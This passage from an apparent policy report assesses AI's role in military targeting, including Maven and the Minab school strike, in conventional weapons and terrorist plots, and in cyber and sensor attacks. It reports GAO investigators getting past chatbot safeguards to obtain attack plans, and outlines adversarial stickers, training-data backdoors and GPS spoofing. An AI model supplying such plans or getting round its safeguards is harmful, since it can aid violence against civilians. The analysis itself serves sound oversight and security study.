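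These gains in speed and labour are impressive, but the published results don't give an error rate, and practice targets are a poor test of whether soldiers would notice a family in the building. The army's goal was for a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split that work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

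By 2025, decision-support systems were also well established in the war in Ukraine. Kahn and colleagues name three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations.

The largest known use of Maven began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "advanced AI tools" were helping his forces sift data in seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of users rose after January from about 50,000 to over 100,000. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before Maven.

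None of these figures shows how many of the targets AI proposed. "Helped" could mean the software found a missile launcher nobody knew about, or matched an aircraft to a base that had been on a list for years. Reports that commanders used Claude through Maven come from journalists rather than official statements.

Officers could check an average of 342 targets a day. If each review took 20 minutes, 15 officers working eight-hour shifts could review every target once. Real reviews involve more people, but a military with 100,000 Maven users could find enough people.

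By July, targets were running short. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that Cooper had told his superiors the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces and ships in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

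### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. According to Just Security, the school got its own fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field between 2013 and 2016. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the school as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly used those records without checking newer images.

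Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Only unnamed officials have described AI's part in the strike, and their accounts have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review attributed the strike to old intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

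These accounts are compatible. An old record could have put the school on the list, Maven could have passed it on as a recommendation, and a person could then have approved it.

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings that the data were badly out of date because they were in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, commanders accepted the target the platform showed them but ignored its warning about that target, which excessive trust in the computer would not fully explain. Senator Kaine's office also asked in a 2026 letter why the military ignored an analyst's concerns about the school. More human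 review would not have helped much if nobody acted on what the reviewers said.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. The software now flags inconsistencies in the intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently. It also can't correct the military's official databases, so a wrong label can remain until a person fixes it.

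### Whether the software makes strikes more precise

One argument for these systems is that people make terrible targeting mistakes without them. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Probasco notes that the old manual targeting process left plenty of room for error, and software can also show civilian buildings and friendly troops on the same map as the target.

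These are good reasons to think AI could make strikes more precise, but the evidence that it has done so is weak. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Maven has probably improved since then, and a system with mediocre accuracy can still be useful if it finds things nobody had time to look for and a person checks each one.

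*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, but the military keeps Maven's role in individual strikes secret, so the increase could have other causes.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in the Syrian village of Barisha, where Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If the survivor is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to conclude that the people in it were enemies.

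### Evidence that people defer to machines

Critics worry mainly about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested for this bias with a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the symbol on one of them. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

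The robot disagreed with participants at random, and when it did, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, although the robot had told them that it could be wrong. They weren't following it blindly, because the figures imply that they gave up about 72 per cent of their wrong answers but only 53 per cent of their right ones.

In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment on picking out a terrorist, 35 per cent of participants chose the person the AI had named, whom nobody chose without the AI's advice. The participants were unsure of their answers to begin with and never learned how often the AI was right, whereas soldiers may get to know a system's weaknesses.

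People seem to defer less to AI when they know the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to try hard.

In the most relevant test, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, but they were students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, under no pressure to approve large numbers of targets.

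Better software may not solve the problem. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes even after the researchers took it away.

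Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the decision afterwards. The US military's standard check is a three-stage damage assessment. After Minab, the military completed the first two stages within a week. CNN's sources said the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

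## How AI helps people design and make conventional weapons

AI can help engineers design weapons such as missiles and help factories build them. It probably helps most when its users already have skilled staff, materials and somewhere to test. Arms firms have all three, some armed groups have one or two, and a lone attacker usually has none.

### Design and production in arms firms

Engineers simulate a design many times before they build it. A detailed simulation of the air flowing over a drone's wing can take hours, so they can try only a few of the possible shapes. If the wing has six dimensions and each can take five values, there are 15,625 possible designs (5⁶). At two hours each, one computer would need more than three and a half years to simulate them all.

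Engineers can search faster with a surrogate model, a neural network that learns from a sample of simulations to predict the results of the others. If they simulate 500 wings, use the network to rank the rest in seconds, and then simulate the top 20, they need 1,040 hours, or about six weeks. The search is 30 times faster, but the network makes mistakes, and the designs it ranks highest tend to be those it has overrated, so the engineers still have to simulate the finalists.

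AI also helps with control software. A learning program can practise flying a simulated drone millions of times without damaging a real one, while a language model writes and corrects the more ordinary code around that program. In factories, planning software can reschedule production when a part arrives late.

Arms makers publish few measurements of how much time AI saves. The US Navy gave one in December 2025, when it said that Palantir's software had cut schedule planning at a submarine builder from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. The 160 hours amount to four working weeks, while a submarine takes years to build.

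The same arithmetic applies to any weapons programme. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the programme's new length, as a fraction of the old one, is

D = (1 − f) + f/s

If computer-based design takes up a fifth of a five-year programme and becomes 30 times faster, the programme still takes about four years. Even instant design would save only one year. The other four years go on prototypes, test firings, certification and setting up a production line.

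3D printing can shorten some of those later steps. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a primer for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, cites interviewees who said printing can cut the wait for a part from months to days. That saving comes from the printer rather than from AI. The primer describes AI-generated designs, simulated testing and automatic defect detection as expected developments, and gives no figures for them.

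Printed parts vary with the machine and material, and their defects can be hard to detect. Armed forces therefore hesitate to rely on them, though they seem to accept more risk when nobody is on board. The US defence department has relaxed its requirements for printed drone components, so AI-assisted designs may be used in cheap drones well before crewed aircraft.

### Armed groups with workshops

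In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude for weapons work in China, Russia and Yemen. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), some used it to develop software for designing weapons, and others to support intelligence gathering and procurement for weapons programmes.

The Yemeni case is the most informative because the users got as far as a launch. AFP's *Anthropic Says Yemen Fighters Used Claude AI To Build Guided Rockets, Missiles* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen with three weapons development programmes. The users tested a guided rocket, but the test failed and they never fielded a working device, according to the Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026), so AFP's headline overstates the evidence.

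The group's test failed, but most amateurs don't get as far as a test, and the group may have learned from it. However, the group also had a rocket and a place to launch it, which a chatbot did not provide. It is hard to tell how far the group would have got with only textbooks and ordinary software.

The case also provides little evidence about the best models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that none of the weapons cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The company can also monitor only its own users, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any developer.

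Similar evidence comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions had used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews of past missions. They had specialised units and internal training for using AI, and their tools included ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, according to ADF Magazine.

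The former militants Juelich interviewed had last been involved in 2024, so they were describing much weaker models than today's. They were also describing their own success, and may not know whether a chatbot's advice made a bomb work better. Boko Haram had been making bombs for years before chatbots existed.

The claim that AI helped them solve faults is nevertheless plausible. A group that regularly builds weapons can try the advice, see what happens and ask again, much as an AI agent does when it looks for software flaws. Each round takes the group far longer, though, and each failed attempt uses up materials and may injure someone.

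### What a chatbot gives a lone attacker

A general-purpose model can collect information from many places, explain it in plain words and answer follow-up questions. It can adapt software for a drone or suggest why a machine isn't working. It does not supply materials, parts or tools, and reading its answers doesn't replace practice. It also makes mistakes that are hard for a beginner to notice.

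In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how much the four most used chatbots would help plan an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini each produced a plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, but the investigators always got around them with well-known techniques.

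The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. They found some errors, including misplaced roads in one plan and, in another, high walls that would have hidden the targets (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. Google replied that the GAO had tested earlier models.

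The GAO's test is good evidence that the safeguards were weak but much weaker evidence of uplift, since measuring uplift would require a second group of investigators with the same 12 hours and only a search engine. The GAO also ran each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and someone with a written plan would still have to do the hard physical work.

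Other tests of whether chatbots would help gave varied results. Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys, and eight of ten chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). When Tech Against Terrorism tried terrorism-related requests on 27 models, about a third gave answers it considered helpful to terrorists. The two tests used different models and requests, and a response can count as assistance even if it gives only something as harmless-looking as an address.

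*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI is unlikely to change the threat much. It says that AI makes research on targets more efficient, but that there is little evidence of new capabilities and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly says that guns, simple bombs and vehicles remain attractive because they work.

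Many would-be attackers fail at things experts find easy, so an AI assistant that only helps people avoid basic mistakes could still increase the number of successful attacks. Sceptics may underestimate this risk with existing kinds of weapon, though they are probably right to doubt that AI will help people develop new ones.

### Attacks in which the attacker consulted a chatbot

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (ICCT, 2026), an analysis by a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes the increase as a surge. Some increase was inevitable as chatbots became popular, just as most plotters had probably used a search engine by 2010. The number of plots involving AI matters less than whether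 the chatbots' answers made a difference to them.

In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Investigators found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police, according to ASIS International. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The attacker was not a novice but a serving special-forces soldier. ChatGPT may have saved him some searching, but no public evidence shows that it changed the outcome.

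A bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May, killing himself and injuring four people. US prosecutors said he had used an AI chat application to research explosions and that another man had shipped him a large amount of explosive material. The chatbot's information was again the kind that circulates online, and the supplier seems to have helped him more.

The same month, a 16-year-old in Finland attacked a school after spending months refining a manifesto and his plans with a chatbot. He used a knife, so the chatbot could have helped very little with the weapon itself.

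ChatGPT's role in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is harder to judge. In an amended lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped the shooter 3D-print a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate mass-shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. These are claims in a civil case, not findings by investigators. Files for printed gun parts have been online for years, so the alleged help with printing would matter mainly if the shooter could not have made the magazine without it and used the magazine in the attack.

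The scenarios may matter more. If threat consists of intent and capability, months of conversation about killing could raise intent without adding any technical knowledge. Those conversations can also expose an attacker. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings, according to court filings.

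The public evidence does not establish that any attack succeeded only because a chatbot helped. This would be hard to establish even if it were true, because investigators who can read an attacker's questions still can't test what would have happened without the chatbot's answers.

### Printed guns and drones

A 3D-printed gun is the closest thing to a conventional weapon that people can share as a file. Software divides the digital design into layers, and a printer builds the object layer by layer. Someone then has to finish and check the result. The first file for a fully printed working gun appeared online in 2013, long before chatbots could have helped. Designs have improved since, but Grand-Clément and Reinertsen write that printed guns are still generally less durable and more prone to defects than factory-made ones.

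UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) reports that production of these weapons has grown significantly since 2020, mostly among criminals. It counts at least 52 incidents of extremist engagement with them between January 2017 and August 2025, or about six a year, though "engagement" is a looser term than "attack". UNIDIR still places printed weapons on the periphery of the illegal arms trade, and few people have much reason to print a gun where ordinary ones are easy to get.

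After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance groups faced severe shortages of factory-made arms, and some turned to 3D printing. War on the Rocks describes the better printed designs as shoulder-fired weapons that fighters can use repeatedly and repair in the field.

The same groups make drones. People can print a drone's frame, copy its flight software and buy most of the rest as hobby or industrial goods. UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* describes Ukrainian forces as pioneers of printed drones, and armed groups in Myanmar have adopted their tactics. Once one group solves a problem in software, others can copy the solution for free, which they can't do with manual skills.

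AI's contribution to this work is still mostly a forecast. A language model could plausibly help someone adapt a design file, choose printer settings or fix a fault in a drone's code. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen expect AI to play a part in every stage of printing, but skilled finishing and testing would still be needed, and having a design file does not mean that someone can make a usable weapon.

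### What developers forbid and test

AI companies forbid much of this in their terms of use. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited weapons development and explicitly named conventional weapons. Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for violations, shuts down the activity and shares what it learns with the authorities. But both companies also supply armed forces, which have little use for a model that refuses every question about weapons, so whether weapons work is forbidden can depend on the customer.

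Developers publish many tests of their models' cyber abilities and knowledge of biology, but fewer on conventional weapons. One likely reason is that safety frameworks such as Anthropic's concentrate on catastrophes, and a gun or a homemade bomb usually kills far fewer people than a pandemic could. The four threat models in Anthropic's risk report include misaligned AI, chemical and biological weapons, and automated research, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

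Help with conventional weapons is also harder to test than help with cyberattacks. On a cyber range, software can check automatically and safely whether an agent has reached its goal. Someone would have to build a bomb to find out whether advice on making it works. Developers can ask experts to grade the written answers instead, but experts are expensive, and publishing the details would help people who want to build weapons. The GAO redacted its own results for that reason.

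These difficulties apply much less to weapons software. A developer could ask a model to write guidance code for an imaginary drone and let a simulator score it. Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, has begun to examine whether the models' skill in coding and data analysis carries over to targeting and conventional weapons. The team cites the September misuse cases as evidence that it does.

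## Where cyberattacks and weapons meet

Armed forces can use hacking to find targets, cut an enemy's communications before an attack, damage machinery or interfere with weapons. No public evidence shows that attackers used AI in any of the cases below, and only laboratory tests document its abilities in this area. AI's likely contribution to real attacks therefore has to be inferred, with fair confidence for breaking into networks and much less for damaging machinery.

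### Hacked cameras and ship trackers

In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers proposed the name "cyber-enabled kinetic targeting" for hacking that helps someone aim physical weapons. AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* describes two cases, both involving groups linked to Iran.

In December 2021, Imperial Kitten, a group suspected of working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into a ship's platform for AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. The next year, the group gained access to cameras on a ship. On 27 January 2024, it searched for the location of a specific vessel, and five days later US Central Command reported that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired a missile at that vessel. The missile had little effect.

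The correlation that Amazon calls "unmistakable" doesn't show that the search guided the missile. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 2,700 kilometres in five days, so without updates, its position on 27 January would have been useless by the time of the strike. The Houthis were also attacking many ships at the time, and if Imperial Kitten had looked up hundreds of vessels, an attack on one of them would be less surprising. The search may have helped someone choose the ship, but somebody else would then have had to find it again.

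The evidence for the other case is stronger because it includes a statement from the government under attack. On 17 June 2025 MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, accessed a hacked server that carried live video from cameras in Jerusalem. Iran fired missiles at the city six days later, and Israeli authorities reported the same day that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim. Their warning was about cameras in general, not this server.

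Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that planners can use such cameras to adjust their targeting while weapons are in flight. That could work for a drone or cruise missile with a radio link. A ballistic missile mostly follows the course set in its first few minutes, so a camera would be more useful for seeing where it landed and aiming the next one.

Amazon doesn't mention AI in either case. The most obvious use for AI would be to watch the video. A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of footage a day, which would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch in full. An image recogniser could search all of it for a missile launcher or a fresh crater and pass on a few clips. The software that commanders use to select targets could then match these with other records. AI agents could also do the tedious work of finding poorly protected cameras. It might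 then be worth hacking a camera at an otherwise unimportant shop or car park for its view of the street.

### Viasat and the invasion of Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network run by the American company Viasat. The attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN device and reached the part of the network Viasat used to manage customers' modems, according to The Hacker News' *Russian Wiper Malware Likely Behind Recent Cyberattack on Viasat KA-SAT Modems* (2022). From there, the attacker sent destructive commands to tens of thousands of modems. The security firm SentinelOne linked the damage to AcidRain, a "wiper" program that erases a device's stored data. *Reviewing the 2022 KA SAT incident and implications for distributed communication environments* notes that some of the network's modems also flooded it with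 traffic that day, causing further disruption.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) counts several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Reed (2022) adds that 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring or control. Britain, the United States and the EU blamed Russia in May 2022, but Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. The number of disabled modems is a poor measure of the military benefit, which depends on which Ukrainian units had no other way to communicate.

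None of these accounts mentions AI, and the attack took place nine months before ChatGPT's release. An AI agent might be able to do something similar now. The attackers got in through a badly configured device and then moved towards the machines that manage the network, which resembles what agents have done on simulated office networks.

AI might help planners most with timing. Hackers who break in months before an invasion may lose their access, and hackers who start late may not be ready. If they had a 10 per cent chance each month of losing access to a network, they would have a 53 per cent chance of still having it after six months. If they started with access to five networks and could lose each one independently, they would have a 98 per cent chance of still having at least one. Hackers could maintain these backups more easily if AI reduced the work each break-in takes. But the backups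 would help only if they served the same purpose, and an army may not have five communications networks that matter equally.

### Damaging machinery

Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, is still the best-known cyberattack to have destroyed machinery. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), of the security firm Symantec, found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that it used four zero-days and had infected about 100,000 computers by late September 2010. Most of these infections did no physical damage, because Stuxnet sabotaged only a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motor drives. Where it found one, it changed the motors' speed and hid the change from the plant's operators. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), at the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium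 at Natanz.

Stuxnet's makers had to know what equipment the plant used and which speeds would damage it. Building a wiper takes much less knowledge, since it can erase a modem in Munich about as well as one in Kyiv. AI could help with some of the work of learning about a plant, for example by reading thousands of pages of stolen engineering documents. But it can't work out a setting that only the plant's engineers know and that isn't in those documents.

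Industrial controllers also vary, so an exploit for one model may fail on the next. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude as a design aid to help adapt an exploit from one WAGO controller to another, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). But they still had to give Claude a lot of guidance, and they accidentally destroyed hardware along the way. That might not matter to an attacker who only wants to break a controller, but an attacker who wants to make a turbine spin too fast needs the controller to keep working.

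Mistakes also cost more in a plant than in an office network. An agent that tries a wrong password can usually try another within seconds. A wrong command to a pump may trip a safety device or bring an engineer running. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of success at each attempt. With 20 attempts and nobody watching, it would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time. But if every failure carries a 30 per cent chance that staff notice and disconnect it for good, its chance of ever succeeding is

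P = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 27%

no matter how many attempts it makes. The attacker could practise on a copy of the plant, but that requires either the same equipment or a simulation accurate enough to predict how the real machinery would respond. Some protections, such as a pressure-relief valve that opens mechanically, also keep working whatever the software does.

AISI has tested models on industrial equipment in its Cooling Tower range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 failed to complete it. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the range, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

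Those three successes are the best public evidence that an AI agent can carry out an industrial attack without human help, but the test conditions differed considerably from those at a real power station. AISI gave the model a foothold in the network at the start, and nobody defended the network. A simulated plant also behaves as its builders expected, while a real one has worn parts, undocumented repairs and operators who may notice a strange noise. AISI said in May that it was developing ranges with active defences. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, an American testbed for language models and agents in power systems.

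Stopping a plant is easier than damaging it in a chosen way. Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* relays a Telegraph report that a cyberattack in July 2026 stopped a small British power plant for four days, and that the suspects are hackers with ties to Iran. The national electricity supply was unaffected. The authorities have published no technical account, so it isn't known how the hackers got in, whether they broke anything or whether AI helped them. The operators might have shut the plant down themselves as a precaution.

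### Hacking the weapons themselves

Modern weapons are full of software, which an attacker can reach without an internet connection through radio and radar receivers, USB ports or maintenance systems. GAO's 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reviewed the Pentagon's tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons under development. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions.

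The testers mostly used simple methods. Two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords online. Operators also missed intrusions. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and one intrusion alarm was red so often that operators ignored it. When a different team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Known flaws often went unfixed, and one programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier assessment.

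Some programme officials objected that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would. That is a fair objection to the one-hour figure, but in other ways the testers were more limited than an enemy would be. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while an enemy could spend years. Testers often could not attack the contractors' networks or other connected systems. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably didn't know the full extent of the problem. The weapons were still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix them before anyone used them in combat.

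These tests predate today's AI agents, and none of the results depended on AI. Agents might now make such flaws easier to find, especially in the commercial and open-source software that many weapons contain. Attackers can study that software for as long as they like. Weapon-specific code is harder to obtain, although attackers can recover some from a crashed drone with an unencrypted computer. Slow patching would make the problem worse. Officials on one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Such testing is reasonable because a bad update to a missile can be catastrophic.

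A GAO follow-up in March 2021 found that the armed forces had improved in several areas. However, Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* reports that contracts for some weapons still had missing or unclear cybersecurity requirements. Manufacturers have little reason to supply security measures that their contracts don't clearly require.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, rated 6 of 12 systems as survivable, meaning able to withstand the threats they would face, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. The share rose from 30 to 50 per cent, but a result at least this good would occur by chance about one time in eight if nothing had changed. The systems also differ from year to year, and the ratings cover physical and electronic attack as well as hacking. DOT&E attributed the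 2025 shortfalls mainly to cyber vulnerabilities.

The same report shows how slowly some checks happen. The US Air Force is introducing new software, Block 20, in the centres where it plans and directs air operations. DOT&E recommended a cyber assessment of the software's supply chain in its reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and had to repeat it for 2025. In February 2025, testers visited a centre running Block 20, but operational constraints and poor support from the programme office kept them from collecting usable data on it.

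In June 2026, GAO found that staff cuts at DOT&E since May 2025 had limited how thoroughly the office could oversee weapons testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that the remaining officers had to cover more programmes, often outside their expertise. GAO identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a confirmed case.

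### Deceiving the AI inside a weapon

An enemy can attack a weapon's AI by changing what its sensors pick up, which doesn't require breaking into a computer. It can also poison the AI's training data. Most of the experimental evidence comes from road signs and self-driving cars, which researchers can study much more openly than missiles.

To deceive an image recogniser, researchers take a copy of its neural network and calculate which changes to a picture would push the network most strongly towards a wrong answer. They then look for a version of those changes that they can print and still works from different distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used this method to design black and white stickers, which they put on a stop sign. In every laboratory image, and in 84.8 per cent of video frames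 from a moving car, the network mistook the stop sign for another sign the researchers had chosen.

That network only had to label a sign, whereas a weapon's software also has to find its target in a wider scene, and an enemy will rarely have a copy of the software. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a follow-up by much of the same team, comes closer to these conditions. The researchers designed a poster to hide a stop sign from one detector and tested it on another. The poster fooled the second detector in 85.9 per cent of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2 per cent outdoors.

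Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a case that more closely resembles military use in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They placed printed patterns on or near cars, photographed them from above, and found that the patterns made the cars significantly harder for the software to detect. They also had to deal with changing light and camera distance.

A drone captures many images of its target as it approaches. If a printed pattern fooled the software in 64 per cent of frames, and each frame were independent, it would fool the software ten times in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because consecutive frames look much alike and errors tend to cluster. A thermal camera may not detect the pattern at all. For now, an army that wants to hide a tank probably gets more from a net or an inflatable decoy, neither of which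 requires knowledge of the enemy's software.

Corrupted training data can create a weakness that ordinary tests miss. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign recogniser that misclassified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs but otherwise worked normally. After they retrained the network for another task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. A developer who downloads a ready-made network and adapts it for a drone could therefore inherit a weakness that someone else planted.

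Getting bad examples into training data can be cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that they could have corrupted 0.01 per cent of a large public image collection for $60, because the collection was a list of web addresses and some had expired and were for sale. An archive of combat video has no such addresses, so an enemy would need an insider, a hacked server or a way to stage misleading scenes in front of the cameras, and the people who label the footage might notice. The experiments show that the method works once the bad data are in, but getting them in may be the hardest part in a military programme.

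False sensor signals have the best record outside the laboratory. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 test in which researchers sent counterfeit satellite signals to a small helicopter drone. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it flew down towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. Ukraine now uses electronic warfare to send Russian Shahed drones off course. But these attacks target satellite receivers, which involve no AI, and jamming is one reason drone makers have been replacing satellite navigation with cameras.

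There is less evidence about false signals that deceive the AI itself. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied a self-driving system that detects obstacles by bouncing laser light off them. In about 75 per cent of attempts, adding false reflections made the software detect an obstacle that wasn't there. They tested the effect on the software with recorded sensor data. An attacker in the field would have to keep a laser aimed at a moving sensor, which would be much harder with a drone approaching at 200 km/h. Many cheap drones also carry only a camera, so they have no laser sensor to deceive.

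## Why the biological case is different

In biology, AI is mainly a design aid. It can analyse data, propose a design or suggest why an experiment failed, but a person still has to do the laboratory work. In cyberattacks and in weapons already in the field, AI can also be the operator. The agents that broke into Zero Energy needed no one to do physical work for them, and a drone that picks its own target already has the motors to reach it.

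### How much time AI can save

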